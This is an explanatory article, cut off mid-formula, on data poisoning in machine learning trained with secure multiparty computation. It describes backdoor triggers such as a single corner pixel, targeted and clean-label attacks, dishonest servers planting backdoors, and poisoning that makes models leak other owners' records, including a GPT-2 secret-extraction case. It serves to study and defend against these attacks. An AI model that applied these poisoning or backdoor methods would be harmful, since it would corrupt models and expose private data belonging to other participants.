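# Data poisoning in machine learning with secure multiparty computation, and ways to limit it

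## Private training with MPC and where bad data enters

Secure multiparty computation (MPC) is a family of cryptographic protocols that let several parties compute a function of their private inputs and learn nothing beyond its output. If the function is a training algorithm and the inputs are datasets, the parties get a model trained on all their records without seeing each other's. Data poisoning means putting chosen records or labels into the training data to change how the model behaves. MPC hides every participant's records, including poisoned ones, so the other parties cannot inspect them directly.

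Organisations want this kind of training when they would gain from pooling their data but cannot. *Helen* (Zheng, Popa and colleagues, 2019) describes two such cases. In the first, two large North American banks wanted a better model for detecting money laundering. Launderers move assets between institutions, so each bank sees only part of the trail, but privacy rules and competition keep the banks from sharing customer data. In the second, a healthcare provider wanted to predict flu outbreaks from the records of seven medical organisations to decide where to send vaccination vans. Rare diseases raise the same problem because a single hospital typically has data on only a few such patients (Filienko, De Cock and Pentyala, 2026, *Federated Generation of Synthetic RNA-seq Data*). A data owner is a participant who contributes training data or a model trained on it.

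### Arithmetic on shares

Most MPC training uses secret sharing, which splits a value into random-looking pieces that reveal it only to someone who combines enough of them. For example, a hospital can share the number 5 among three servers using arithmetic modulo 17, where numbers wrap around to 0 after 16. It draws two shares at random, say 12 and 3, and sets the third to 7, because 12 + 3 + 7 = 22, which is 5 modulo 17. Each server gets one share. If the two servers holding 12 and 3 combine their shares, they still learn nothing about the number, because the missing share is equally likely to be any of 17 values, and each would give a different secret.

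Now a second hospital shares the number 9 as 4, 15 and 7. To add the two secrets, each server adds the two shares it holds modulo 17, which gives 16, 1 and 14. These sum to 31, which is 14 modulo 17, the sum of 5 and 9. The servers don't need to communicate to do this, or to multiply a shared value by a public constant.

Multiplying two shared values is harder. The product $(x_1+x_2+x_3)(y_1+y_2+y_3)$ expands into nine terms, and only three of them pair shares held by the same server. The scheme that Filienko and colleagues use therefore gives each server two of the three shares of each value: the first server holds shares 1 and 2, the second holds 2 and 3, and the third holds 3 and 1. For each of the nine terms, some server then has both shares it needs, but two colluding servers can now reconstruct everything. In the example, the first server computes 12·4 + 12·15 + 3·4, which is 2 modulo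 17, and the other two get 1 and 8. The total is 11, which matches 5·9 = 45 modulo 17. The servers mask these results with random numbers that sum to zero, and each sends its masked result to one neighbour, so that every server again holds two shares. Each multiplication therefore requires the servers to exchange messages, and any later step that needs the product has to wait for them.

Two-server systems usually multiply two secret-shared numbers $x$ and $y$ using a Beaver triple, which consists of secret shares, prepared in advance, of two random numbers $a$ and $b$ and their product $c$. The servers reveal $x-a$ and $y-b$, which look random, and use them to compute shares of $xy$ locally. *VeilTune* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a language model this way, using one triple and one round of communication per product.

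Model weights are fractions, but shares have to come from a finite set of whole numbers because nobody can draw a uniformly random real number. Floating point would not help much, since adding two floating-point numbers means aligning their exponents, which are secret. Systems therefore use fixed point, which multiplies each value by a power of two and rounds. With four fractional bits, 1.5 becomes 24 and 2.25 becomes 36. Their product, 864, has eight fractional bits, so the servers divide it by 16 to get back to four. The result, 54, represents 3.375.

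That division is known as truncation. Xie and colleagues work modulo $2^{64}$ and let each server truncate its own share. This requires no communication, but for a product of value $x$ it fails with a probability of about $|x|\cdot 2^{-31}$, and a failure throws the result off by about $2^{32}$. Other protocols truncate with extra communication. *Quantum-Enhanced Processing with Tensor-Network Frontends for Privacy-Aware Federated Medical Diagnosis* (2026) models a three-server setting in which multiplying two $k$-bit values takes $3k$ bits of communication and truncating the product takes another $6k$, for a total of 72 bytes per 64-bit multiplication.

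Comparisons take more work because, to find out whether a shared number is negative, the servers convert it into shares of its individual bits and evaluate a Boolean circuit on them over several rounds. This matters for poisoning because tests of whether a hidden record looks suspicious consist largely of comparisons.

### Owners, servers and adversaries

Data owners usually send shares of their data to a small group of servers and disconnect, and the servers run the protocol. Damie, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Sparse Matrix Multiplications and their Applications to Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, call this the outsourced setting. They explain that with secret sharing, communication grows with the square of the number of computing parties, so thousands of owners could not all run the protocol. In the experiments in *SafeNet* (Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea, 2022), for instance,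 20 owners contribute data to frameworks with two, three or four servers. Privacy in this setting depends on the servers not pooling their shares.

Not every owner accepts that. The banks told Zheng and colleagues that they were not comfortable relying on their competitors' behaviour to protect sensitive business data. In Helen, the system that came out of those conversations, the owners run the protocol themselves, and each owner's data stays private even if all the others collude.

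Cryptographers classify protocols by the misbehaviour they withstand. Semi-honest security protects against parties that follow the protocol but try to learn more than they should from the messages they receive. Malicious security protects against parties that deviate from the protocol arbitrarily. A common way to achieve malicious security is to attach a hidden checksum (a message authentication code) to every shared value. The servers hold shares of $\alpha x$ alongside shares of $x$, where $\alpha$ is a secret key that no single server knows. To avoid detection, a server that adds 1 to its share of $x$ would also have to add $\alpha$ to its share of the checksum, but it can only guess $\alpha$. The other servers therefore notice the mismatch with high probability and abort.

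Malicious security can make training slow. Zheng and colleagues estimated that a standard training algorithm on SPDZ, a general-purpose maliciously secure protocol, would need about three months to fit a linear regression for four parties with 100,000 records each and 90 features. Helen, which they built for linear models only, took under three hours. Most work on cryptographic collaborative learning aims for weaker security and assumes semi-honest parties that do not collude, according to the survey *SoK* (2026).

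### Secure training on poisoned inputs

Even malicious security, the stronger grade, does not prevent poisoning, because of how cryptographers define security.

*Secure Multiparty Computation for Privacy-Preserving Data Mining* (Lindell and Pinkas, 2009) sets out the standard definition of security, which compares a real protocol with an ideal world. In the ideal world, all participants send their inputs to an incorruptible trusted party, which computes the agreed function and returns to each participant the prescribed output. A real protocol is secure if, for every adversary attacking it, some adversary in the ideal world achieves essentially the same joint result, meaning the same outputs for the honest parties and the same knowledge for the attacker. The definition is powerful because an adversary in the ideal world receives only its own output and cannot interfere with the computation,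 although it can still choose its input.

Suppose a hospital relabels a thousand malignant scans as benign before sharing them. In the ideal world, it would send the same relabelled scans to the trusted party, who would train on them and return a poisoned model. The real protocol produces the same model, so it meets the definition of security even though the model misses tumours.

Lindell and Pinkas write that when honest parties are not in the majority, nothing can stop a malicious party from refusing to take part, substituting a different input or aborting early. They call free choice of input "arguably, a legitimate strategy". That seems right for an election, one of their examples, where a secure protocol ensures that a coalition can do no more than vote for its preferred candidate. But training has no limit on influence comparable to counting each ballot once. A small batch of records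 that share an unusual feature may determine the model's output whenever that feature appears.

Zheng and colleagues put poisoning outside Helen's threat model and state that malicious MPC in general "does not prevent an attacker from choosing incorrect initial inputs", since there is no way to enforce correct ones. Malicious security still restricts a poisoner somewhat, though it does not ensure that the labels are true. An owner in Helen cannot switch datasets between rounds of training or pass off another owner's hidden input as its own. It also has to choose its poison without seeing the honest owners' data.

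Later work has mostly kept the exclusion. Damie and colleagues (2025), who study training on secret-shared data, exclude poisoning "in line with related works" and assume that data owners provide well-formed inputs. They name a narrow attack in which owners forge inputs to make the protocol reveal private information. Assuming well-formed inputs does not prevent other poisoning, because a mislabelled record can be well formed. *HE-OFT* (2026), which computes on encrypted data instead of using MPC, proves that honest clients' data stays private when other clients misbehave, but explicitly does not guarantee correctness in that case.

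A poisoner does not have to be malicious in the cryptographic sense, because a party that follows the protocol exactly still chooses its inputs. Xie and colleagues make this point about their semi-honest adversary, a data owner that can add extra public sentences to its training batches. Under earlier protocols, the answers let it copy the other party's private model component. In the outsourced setting, an owner that shares poisoned records and then goes offline has also followed the protocol exactly.

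Chaudhari and colleagues respond by changing the definition of a secure training protocol. Their trusted party trains on the datasets of all owners, poisoned or not. A protocol is secure only if it matches this trusted party and, separately, the resulting model still classifies new samples correctly with high probability when some bounded number of owners are poisoned. Cryptography can meet the first requirement, but meeting the second depends on the choice of training algorithm or on checks on the data.

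### Three entry points

An attacker can corrupt a jointly trained model at three places, and a defence at one of them may do nothing at the others.

Poisoned data enters when an owner shares its records with the servers. The servers then run the training algorithm as specified on the poisoned dataset, so the attacker can influence the model only through that algorithm. If the algorithm averages over all records or limits the effect of each one, the attacker cannot bypass those steps.

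Poisoned models enter where data owners train locally and contribute the result. The best-known arrangement is federated learning, in which participants repeatedly send model updates instead of data to a coordinator, which combines them into a new global model and sends it back for the next round. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields, lists poisoning and backdoors by malicious participants among the hazards of federated learning. Model poisoning gives an attacker at least as much power as data poisoning, because the attacker can train on poisoned records and submit the resulting update, or submit numbers that no dataset would produce, such as an honest update multiplied by a hundred.

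Updates can reveal a lot about the data behind them, so federated systems often add secure aggregation, a protocol that reveals only the sum of the participants' updates. Lindell and Pinkas describe a toy version. The first participant adds a random number to its value and passes the result on, each of the others adds its own value in turn, and the first participant subtracts the random number at the end. They also show that two colluding participants can subtract what one sent from what the other received to learn the sum of the values of everyone between them. With a sound protocol, the coordinator sees only the total. If one update is a hundred times too large, the coordinator may notice that the total is strange but can't tell from it which participant was responsible.

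The remaining route is to deviate from the protocol: the attacker controls a party in the computation and alters values during training. Chaudhari and colleagues cite work by Escudero and others in which malicious parties in a protocol with only semi-honest security planted a backdoor in a support vector machine, a classical type of classifier. Malicious security blocks this route if the attacker corrupts no more parties than the protocol tolerates, but it does not stop poisoned data or poisoned models.

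### What attackers want from the model

Poisoning attacks also differ in their aim. The money-laundering model can serve for examples.

In a backdoor attack, poisoned training data makes the model give an answer the attacker chose whenever an input contains a trigger pattern. A corrupt bank might add transfers labelled legitimate whose amounts all end in the same unusual number of cents. If the model learns the association, launderers who know the ending can move money past it, while the model behaves normally on all other transfers.

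A targeted attack changes the model's answer on a few inputs that the attacker chose in advance, such as one shell company's transactions, and needs no trigger. The bank could contribute many records that closely resemble that company's activity and label them harmless.

Indiscriminate poisoning is meant to lower the model's overall accuracy. The bank might flip a large share of its labels, perhaps to spoil a tool that its competitors would also use. This is the crudest kind of poisoning and the easiest to notice, because anyone who tests the finished model on clean data will see the lower accuracy. Backdoor and targeted attacks can be harder to notice because they can leave ordinary accuracy almost unchanged.

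In a clean-label attack, which may serve a targeted attack or a backdoor, the attacker alters records slightly and leaves their labels correct. Suppose a data owner contributes photographs of harmless skin lesions, correctly labelled harmless, after adjusting the pixels so that a neural network represents them much as it represents one specific melanoma. A dermatologist reviewing the files would find nothing to correct, but the trained model may classify that melanoma as harmless.

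In experiments by Chaudhari and colleagues, poisoning the data of one owner out of twenty was enough to create a backdoor that always worked. An attacker can also use poisoned data to make the model leak other owners' data.

### Cleaning data that nobody can read

Outside MPC, whoever trains a model can inspect the data first. They can read a sample of records, plot the outliers, ask a supplier about a suspicious batch, or run software that removes records with unusual gradients or activations. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) notes that such sanitisation does not carry over directly to private training because of the privacy constraints. Each owner can still clean its own data before sharing it, and honest owners should, but an owner who intends to poison the model will not.

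In principle the servers could run the cleaning software inside MPC, since MPC can compute any function. But a program on hidden data cannot safely branch on the data's values unless the final output would reveal the branch anyway. Lindell and Pinkas illustrate this with two parties who check whether their secret numbers are equal. The parties compare the numbers bit by bit from the leading bit and stop at the first difference. If they stop after the sixth comparison, both learn that the first five bits agree, which the answer "not equal" alone would not reveal.

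The servers have to do the same work whatever the data. Instead of using an if-statement, they compute both outcomes, $u$ and $v$, and combine them with a hidden bit $b$ as $b\cdot u+(1-b)\cdot v$. Xie and colleagues use this method to discard training steps ruined by a truncation failure. The size of the gradient determines whether the hidden bit cancels a step, and neither party learns which steps were discarded. Cleaning software would have to treat suspicious records the same way, multiplying their contributions by a hidden zero instead of deleting them, so each would still take as much computation as any other record throughout training. A routine that repeats until no outliers remain would need a number of passes fixed in advance. Even skipping the zeros in a mostly empty table requires revealing some information, and Damie and colleagues make the number of non-zero entries per row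 public to do it.

Even if the servers can do the computation needed to test records for poisoning under MPC, the records and the results stay hidden, so no analyst can review borderline cases. The test has to be accurate without human review, using thresholds set beforehand that an attacker may know.

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

Two cryptographic tools let an owner show something about its data without revealing the data itself. A commitment is a short value that fixes the hidden data, so the owner cannot later substitute other data. A zero-knowledge proof convinces others that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. Zheng and colleagues give the example of proving that a Sudoku has a solution without disclosing the solution.

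Helen uses both, and its design shows what they can and cannot do about poison. Each owner has a table of features $X$ and a list of target values $y$. For linear models, training needs only two summaries of them:

$$A=(X^TX+\rho I)^{-1},\qquad b=X^Ty,$$

where $\rho$ is a public constant. With 90 features, $A$ has 90 rows and 90 columns however many records the owner holds, and this is much of the reason why Helen is fast. The owner encrypts the summaries and sends them to everyone, and the encryption doubles as a commitment. It then proves in zero knowledge that they have the right form. To do so it factors them as $A=V\Theta V^T$ and $b=V\Sigma y^*$. It proves that $V$ is orthogonal, that the diagonal matrices $\Theta$ and $\Sigma$ fit together, and that the entries of $A$ and $b$ lie within an agreed range. In every later round it proves that it used the committed values.

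All these proofs show only that the owner's values are consistent. Zheng and colleagues let the owner pick $V$, $\Sigma$ and $y^*$ freely, on the grounds that it could have picked $X$ and $y$ freely anyway. If an owner reverses the sign of every target value, $y^*$ and $b$ change sign, $A$ stays the same, and every equation in the proofs still holds. The entries keep the same magnitude, so a range check that treats positive and negative values alike also passes. The owner has then provably and irrevocably committed to a dataset that pulls the model in the wrong direction.

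Range checks on the raw inputs would not catch reversed targets either, at least where the target values lie symmetrically around zero. Zheng and colleagues suggest supplementing Helen with such checks, with cross-validation during training to find owners whose data does not help, and with fine-tuning or pruning of the finished model. Of these, cross-validation is the most likely to catch reversed targets, because it compares one owner's data with everyone else's.

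## What one poisoned data owner can do to the model

In Helen, checks on the owners' data are optional. Chaudhari and colleagues measured what happens without any checks, when one owner submits poisoned records and the servers train on everything they receive. Hayes and Ohrimenko had already shown in 2018, in *Contamination Attacks and Mitigation in Multi-Party Machine Learning*, that a single party can contaminate a jointly trained model this way. Chaudhari and colleagues tested the threat on working MPC frameworks and compared different levels of cryptographic security.

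### Owners, models and attacks

The experiments use MP-SPDZ, an open-source library of MPC protocols, in four settings: two or three servers with semi-honest security, and three or four servers with malicious security. Each setting tolerates one corrupt server. The experiments use fixed-point arithmetic with 16 fractional bits and a three-piece approximation of the sigmoid, the smooth curve that turns a logistic regression's score into a probability.

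Chaudhari and colleagues simulated the data owners by splitting MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, among 20 owners and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of small clothing pictures, among 10. The mix of classes varied somewhat from owner to owner. They trained logistic regression on the digits and neural networks with one to three hidden layers on the clothing. The easiest task was to tell the digit 1 from the digit 7.

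The backdoor attack is BadNets, from 2017. The corrupt owner takes 100 images of one class, adds the trigger to each, labels them as another class and mixes them into its dataset. In the easy digit task, the trigger is one white pixel in the top left corner, which is meant to make the model classify a 1 as a 7. On the clothing data, the attack is meant to make the model classify T-shirts as trousers. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so the poison makes up about one image in 600, or about one in 130 when the task uses only 1s and 7s.

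In the targeted attacks, the owner submits 100 specific images with wrong labels. In one version, the owner chooses images that a separately trained model classifies correctly with high confidence, so their predicted labels should be hard to change. In the other, the owner chooses images on which that model has low confidence.

### Results with one poisoned owner

| Task | Backdoor success | Accuracy with backdoor | Targeted success, high-confidence | Targeted success, low-confidence | Accuracy under targeted attack |
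|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7, logistic regression | 100% | about 98.98% | 98% | 94% | falls by about 10% (high-confidence) or 5% (low-confidence) |
| All ten digits, logistic regression | 100% | 89.14% | 83% | 90% | 87.34% |
| Fashion-MNIST, three hidden layers | 100% | 84.07% | 100% | 100% | 82.27% |

These figures are for three servers, with semi-honest security in the lower two rows. Networks with one or two hidden layers did no better on the clothing data, where every attack on them reached 100%.

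The 100 poisoned images can override 60,000 because only they affect how the model treats the white pixel. Logistic regression gives each pixel a weight. For an image with pixel values $x_j$, label $y$ and predicted probability $p$, training adjusts the weight of pixel $j$ in proportion to $(p-y)\,x_j$. The digits sit in the middle of the picture and the corner is black, so $x_j=0$ there for every honest image, and honest images never change the corner pixel's weight. The poisoned images keep changing it until the model classifies a marked 1 as a 7. The same weight then applies to any other image with the mark.

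Chaudhari and colleagues looked for a similar gap in Adult, a census dataset used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Their trigger sets the capital-loss field to 1 because no high earner in the data has that value.

A few of the percentages may overstate the attack's effect. The paper describes the 100 images that the attacker poisons and the 100 used to measure success in the same terms, so they may be the same images. This hardly matters for logistic regression, given how the corner pixel works, but for the neural networks, part of the 100% could be memorisation of those images. The low-confidence results also include some errors the model would have made anyway. On Adult, the model already misclassified more than half of the low-confidence targets before any poisoning, and Chaudhari and colleagues dropped that version of the attack there.

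### Whether anyone would notice

Chaudhari and colleagues call their attacks stealthy and write that monitoring standard accuracy metrics would not reveal them. This is true of the backdoor, since accuracy on clean 1s and 7s stayed near 98.98% even when ten of the twenty owners were poisoned. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) found similar results in training without MPC. Its backdoors succeeded at least 96.7% of the time across several kinds of classifier. Clean accuracy on MNIST changed by at most 1.15 percentage points, and the largest loss on Fashion-MNIST was 3.3 points, with a fifth of the data poisoned.

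The claim fits the targeted attacks less well. Telling 1s from 7s is easy, so most people would be suspicious of a model that scores 89% where 99% is normal. The loss is smaller in the harder tasks. On both the ten digits and the clothing, the model scores 1.8 points below the backdoored model.

Some of that loss probably comes from the targets themselves, which are taken from the test data and seem to count towards test accuracy. Both test sets have 10,000 images, so 100 flipped targets would account for up to one of the 1.8 points. Only about 2,160 of the test images are 1s and 7s, so the targets would account for between four and five points of the drop on those digits. That is nearly the whole drop in the low-confidence attack but only about half of it in the high-confidence attack. The rest comes from errors on images that the attacker didn't target, and it would also appear in a test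 on fresh data.

However, nobody in joint training can tell that the model has lost one or two points, because there is no unpoisoned joint model to compare it with. An owner can only compare the joint model with one it trains alone. Models trained on a single owner's data averaged about 80% on the ten digits and 72% on the clothing, so even the poisoned joint models, at 87% and 82%, look like a clear improvement. The targeted attacks are therefore fairly stealthy on the harder tasks, mostly because the owners lack a suitable baseline.

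### The price of malicious security

The backdoor worked equally well in all four settings on the 1-and-7 task. On the ten digits and the clothing, it succeeded in 100% of cases both with three semi-honest servers and with four servers under malicious security. These results are as expected from the definition of security, but the stronger protocols took longer. The table gives the training time for one epoch (one pass over the training data), and Chaudhari and colleagues expect a model to need at least ten epochs.

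| Task | Three servers, semi-honest | Three servers, malicious | Four servers, malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7, logistic regression | 2.63 s | 32.54 s | 5.28 s |
| Adult, one small hidden layer | 8.72 s | 223.15 s | 18.54 s |
| All ten digits, logistic regression | 243.55 s | not reported | 588.42 s |
| Fashion-MNIST, three hidden layers | 565.45 s | not reported | 1,392.46 s |

With three servers, malicious security multiplied the training time by 12 on the digits and by almost 26 on Adult. A fourth server reduces the factor to between 2 and 2.5, but the owners must find a fourth operator who will not collude with the others. The number of servers can matter more than the level of security. Two servers with semi-honest security needed 151.84 seconds per epoch on the 1-and-7 task, longer than any other setting. Communication also grew, from 155 GB per epoch of the clothing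 network between the three semi-honest servers to 280 GB between the four servers.

The extra cost therefore makes sense only for owners who distrust the servers.

### Poisoning without touching the data

In the 2020 workshop paper *Adversarial Attacks and Countermeasures on Private Training in MPC*, Escudero, Jagielski and colleagues asked whether a dishonest server could get the effect of poisoned data while every owner's data stays clean. They hoped to reduce computation by training with semi-honest security, then using malicious security only for a short test of the model's accuracy on known examples. A server can cheat in a semi-honest protocol, but a bad enough distortion should show up in the test.

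An accuracy test can miss tampering that doesn't lower accuracy. Escudero and colleagues consider protocols in which most servers are honest and a server that breaks the rules can do little more than add errors to the results of multiplications. They found that these errors are enough to plant a backdoor in a support vector machine. On images of the digits 0 and 1, a one-pixel trigger sent 99.8% of images to the attacker's class, up from 1.9% without the tampering. Test accuracy rose from 99.1% to 99.9%, so the tampered model would have passed an accuracy test more easily than the untampered one.

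Their second experiment, on small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection, adds little evidence. The backdoor rate rose from 0.1% to 100%, but the untampered classifier was right only 50% of the time, no better than guessing between two equally common classes. They also simulated the attack in Python instead of running it inside an MPC protocol, and they describe the work as in progress.

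Escudero and colleagues' explanation resembles the case of the white corner pixel. The data hardly varies in some directions, so an attacker can change the model along them without affecting its answers on normal inputs. They suggest removing those directions before training with principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the combinations of features that vary most. This step would probably also remove a trigger that poisoned data introduced in a corner that is black in all honest images, but not one placed where honest images differ. They had not found an efficient way to do the analysis in MPC.

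Malicious security stops this attack, but Escudero and colleagues worried about its overhead. Earlier work had found that using a finished model took about four times the resources under malicious security as under semi-honest security, and they expected a wider gap for training. Later measurements by Chaudhari and colleagues support their concern for three servers but not for four.

Jagielski, Escudero and colleagues (2025) argue in *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC* that an organisation that cheats in a semi-honest protocol runs almost no risk of being caught. This answers another argument for staying with such protocols, that a reputable organisation would not take that risk. They extended the attacks to logistic regression and small neural networks, mostly with little loss of accuracy, and malicious security stopped all of them. They also found that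 a dishonest server can work with a data owner to strengthen the effect of a few poisoned records. A cap on how many records each owner may submit therefore gives less protection under a semi-honest protocol than it seems to.

All of this assumes that the software implements the protocol correctly. In *Rushing at SPDZ*, Kyster, Nielsen and colleagues (2025) examined implementations of a widely used protocol with malicious security. They describe the open-source field as immature, with no production-ready code and a poor understanding of how secure the existing code is.

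### Larger models and real owners

The models in these experiments are tiny by current standards, and the attacks all date from before 2023. The age of the attacks matters less here than it would in a test of a defence. If a method from 2017 already succeeds every time against undefended training, newer methods can only match that success rate, perhaps with less poison or better disguise.

Chaudhari and colleagues describe their targeted attack as an unrestricted version of Witches' Brew, a clean-label attack, meaning one whose poisoned records keep their correct labels. Their own attack can use wrong labels, which makes it easier to carry out. Rose and colleagues, who ran clean-label attacks on a larger network, report that success varies a good deal. The 100% figures should therefore not be assumed to hold for an attacker whose records must pass a label audit.

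Simulating the owners also makes the attack easier in one respect. Chaudhari and colleagues could search the whole Adult dataset for a trigger value that no high earner has, but a real owner sees only its own records and would have to guess what the others hold. A bank that picks an unusual number of cents as its trigger cannot be sure that a competitor's customers never pay such amounts, and every honest payment with that ending counteracts the backdoor. With 100 poisoned records, a few hundred honest records containing the trigger might be enough to weaken it. Nobody seems to have measured this under MPC.

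No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured poisoning in a larger model trained inside MPC. Jagielski and colleagues used small models in a simulator without encryption. *TRIP* (Oikonomou and Sotiraki, 2026) defends secure training against manipulated inputs, but for linear regression. The largest model in this line of work is ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier that Rose and colleagues attacked in 2024. They trained it on ordinary graphics processors and measured the overhead of MPC separately. An attack study needs dozens of full training runs, and they estimated that work comparable to one run would take 696 hours with semi-honest security and 2,734 hours, almost four months, with malicious security.

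Training outside MPC is a reasonable substitute for training inside it, because a correct protocol computes the same model apart from rounding and a few approximated functions. The small models of Chaudhari and colleagues used the same approximations, and the backdoor still worked. ResNet-18 does not seem to resist backdoors either. Rose and colleagues found that, with 5% of the training data poisoned, the network fitted images carrying the trigger much more closely than ordinary ones.

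## Poisoning that makes the model leak other owners' data

A corrupt owner may be more interested in the other owners' records than in the model's answers. MPC hides those records during training, but the trained model retains traces of them and is then made available to users. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) showed that poisoned records can make these traces much easier to extract. The attacker contributes the poisoned records once, before training, and later only queries the finished model. A data owner can do both while following an MPC protocol exactly.

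The paper covers three privacy attacks. In membership inference, the attacker has a record and wants to know whether it was in the training data. If the model was trained on data from a medical trial, knowing that a person's record was included may reveal their diagnosis. In attribute inference, the attacker knows most of a training record and wants to learn a missing field, such as marital status. In data extraction, the attacker tries to recover a secret string, such as a credit card number, from a language model whose training text contains it.

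### How a few wrong labels expose a record

Membership inference works because models are more confident about records they have trained on. For most records the difference is tiny. On one picture of a ship, the classifiers in the paper were between 99.99% and 100% confident if the picture was in their training data, and between 99.98% and 100% if it wasn't. Membership is much easier to detect for outliers, because a model usually gets an odd record right only if it has trained on it.

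The attacker cannot change the victim's record, but it can make it an outlier by choosing what else the model trains on. The model's output has to depend on the victim's own copy, so adding copies with the correct label would not help. The model would then learn the record whether or not the victim had contributed it.

Against a nearest-neighbour classifier, the attack can determine with certainty, from one query, whether a record is in the training data. Such a classifier labels an input by majority vote among the most similar training records, for example the closest five. To test for a benign scan, the attacker adds four copies of it to the training data, two labelled benign and two malignant, plus a slightly altered copy labelled malignant. The attacker then queries the classifier with the original scan. If the victim contributed that scan, the five closest records are the exact copies,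 and "benign" wins three to two. Otherwise the altered scan takes the fifth place, and "malignant" wins three to two.

Neural networks don't have such neat ties, so Tramèr and colleagues use a cruder method, submitting several copies of the target, all with the same wrong label. The model learns to predict that label, and the single correct copy has a strong opposing effect. With 16 wrong copies, confidence in the ship's true label was between 0.4% and 28.5% if the correct copy was in the data, and at most 2.4% if it was not. Any confidence above 2.4% therefore shows that the correct copy was in the data.

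The main experiment targeted 250 random pictures from CIFAR-10 and used models trained on about 25,000 pictures each. The attacker also trained over a hundred similar models (shadow models), with and without each target, to learn what confidence to expect in either case. Without poison, the attacker found 7% of the members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, or one non-member wrongly flagged in a thousand. With eight mislabelled copies per target, it found 59%. To find half of the members, the attacker had to accept a false-positive rate of 24% without poison and 0.05% with it.

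Eight copies are about 0.03% of the training data, but Tramèr and colleagues attacked all 250 pictures at once, so the data contained 2,000 mislabelled pictures, or about 7% of the total. Test accuracy fell from 92% to 88%. Results were similar when they attacked only 50 pictures, and pictures they had not targeted became no easier to identify. The 0.03% figure therefore seems fair for an attacker with a single target, who would also leave accuracy almost unchanged.

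Ordinary records lose the most privacy. Among the 5% of pictures that were hardest to identify as members, four mislabeled copies raised the detection rate from 0.1% to 43%, while pictures that were already outliers were hardly affected. Poisoning also reduces the computation the attack needs. With 16 copies, one fixed confidence threshold for all targets found 43% of members at the same false-positive rate, without any shadow models. When the attacker had only a similar picture, often of the same object from another angle, the detection rate fell by a factor of less than 1.6. A hospital might thus use its own scan of a patient to test whether a competitor had contributed a different scan of that patient.

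Poison can also make membership tests give wrong answers. *What Really is a Member?* (2025) describes an attack that makes a test report a record as a member when the training data contains neither that record nor anything close to it. The paper proves that the better a test works on clean data, the more vulnerable it is to this attack. An owner therefore cannot rely on such a test to check whether someone trained on its data if other participants may have poisoned the model.

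### When one of two owners is corrupt

The attack above needs a target, but Tramèr and colleagues also simulated an attack meant to expose all of another owner's records. In it, two owners pool 12,500 pictures each, as two hospitals might do with MPC. The corrupt owner gives ordinary pictures all the same label, for example "frog". The joint dataset then has about 1,250 ships labelled "ship" and as many labelled "frog". Because the ship labels are so evenly split, the label of each honest picture probably has more effect on the model's output for that picture.

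When the attacker finds half of the honest owner's records, the false-positive rate fell from 24% to 3%. But at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the detection rate rose only from 9% to 16%, so the gain is much smaller for an attacker that has to be nearly certain about each record. A model trained on so many images falsely labelled as frogs would probably also be visibly bad. The honest owner might then discard it, but the attacker could already have queried it.

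### Missing fields and secret numbers

Tramèr and colleagues tested attribute inference on the Adult census data by trying to infer a person's gender from the rest of the record. The attacker submits mislabelled copies of both possible versions of the record, so the model does badly on both. The true record in the training data then noticeably improves the model's performance on the version with the correct gender. With 16 poisoned records per target, the detection rate at 0.1% false positives rose from 1% to 30%.

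Gender can be partly inferred without the model because it correlates with other fields. Without poison, the attack did worse than a guess based on these correlations, so the unpoisoned model did not seem to reveal anything extra. The attack needed at least four poisoned records to beat the guess. The result was weaker for marital status. Poison raised the detection rate from 4% to 18%, but the guess was still better at false-positive rates above 5%.

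The data extraction experiment inserted a random six-digit number into Wikipedia text and trained small versions of GPT-2, an early language model, on that text. The attacker knows the passage before the number and ranks all million possibilities by the probability the model assigns them. Poisoning reduced the median number of guesses needed to find the number from 9,018 to 230, a factor of 39.

That result requires the attacker to choose the passage that precedes the secret, which a data owner can rarely do in another owner's files. An attacker who knows the passage but can't choose it can insert 64 copies, each followed by zeros, which makes the model confident in a wrong continuation. This raised the average leakage from 7.4 to 9.2 bits, so the attacker needed about 3.5 times fewer guesses. This smaller figure is more relevant to joint training between organisations.

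### What MPC still guarantees

Tramèr and colleagues write that their results "cast doubts on the relevance of cryptographic privacy guarantees" for training when parties can choose their data freely. The formal guarantee still holds under the attack, because the corrupt owner would learn just as much in the ideal world by querying a model that the trusted party had trained on the same poisoned data.

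This guarantee keeps the records private only if the model itself reveals little about them, whatever the other owners submit. In the classic example of secure computation, two millionaires find out who is richer, and the output reveals exactly one bit whatever numbers they enter. Nobody has a comparable limit for an ordinary neural network, and the attacker can make the model leak more by choosing its input.

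Still, "relevance" seems too strong a word. Without MPC, the owners would have to hand over their records. With it, an attacker who uses the membership or attribute attack must already have the record, or most of it, and gets an uncertain answer about what is missing. A fairer criticism is that MPC makes this poison harder to spot. Anyone who could read the pooled data would soon find a scan that appears nine times, once with one diagnosis and eight times with another.

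### Learning a statistic of another owner's dataset

An attacker may also use property inference to learn about a dataset as a whole, namely what share of the training records has some property. *Property Inference from Poisoning* (Chase, Ghosh and Mahloujifar, 2021) gives the example of companies that pool their emails to train a spam filter. One company might want to know how many of the others' emails are negative in tone, since a worsening mood near the end of a quarter could point to poor results.

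The argument starts from the Bayes-optimal classifier, which gives each input its most probable label under the distribution that the training data comes from. No classifier is more accurate, and good training algorithms produce classifiers that come close to it. Suppose the attacker contributes 100 of 1,000 emails, 40% of the other companies' negative emails are spam, and no other feature distinguishes that spam from the legitimate negative emails. Without poison, the filter classifies a negative email as legitimate however many negative emails there are, so the attacker can't infer their number from its answer.

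Now the attacker submits 100 negative emails, all labelled spam. If 30% of the other 900 emails are negative, that makes 270, of which 108 are spam. With the poison, 208 of 370 negative emails (56%) are labelled spam, so the filter classifies a negative email as spam. If instead 70% of the honest emails are negative, that makes 630, of which 252 are spam. The poison brings this to 352 of 730 (48%), so the filter classifies a negative email as legitimate. The attacker can therefore tell from one query whether 30% or 70% of the honest emails are negative.

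In general, let $p$ be the poisoned share of the training data, $t$ the share of honest records with the property, and $q$ the probability that such a record has label 1. If all the poison has the property and label 1, that probability becomes

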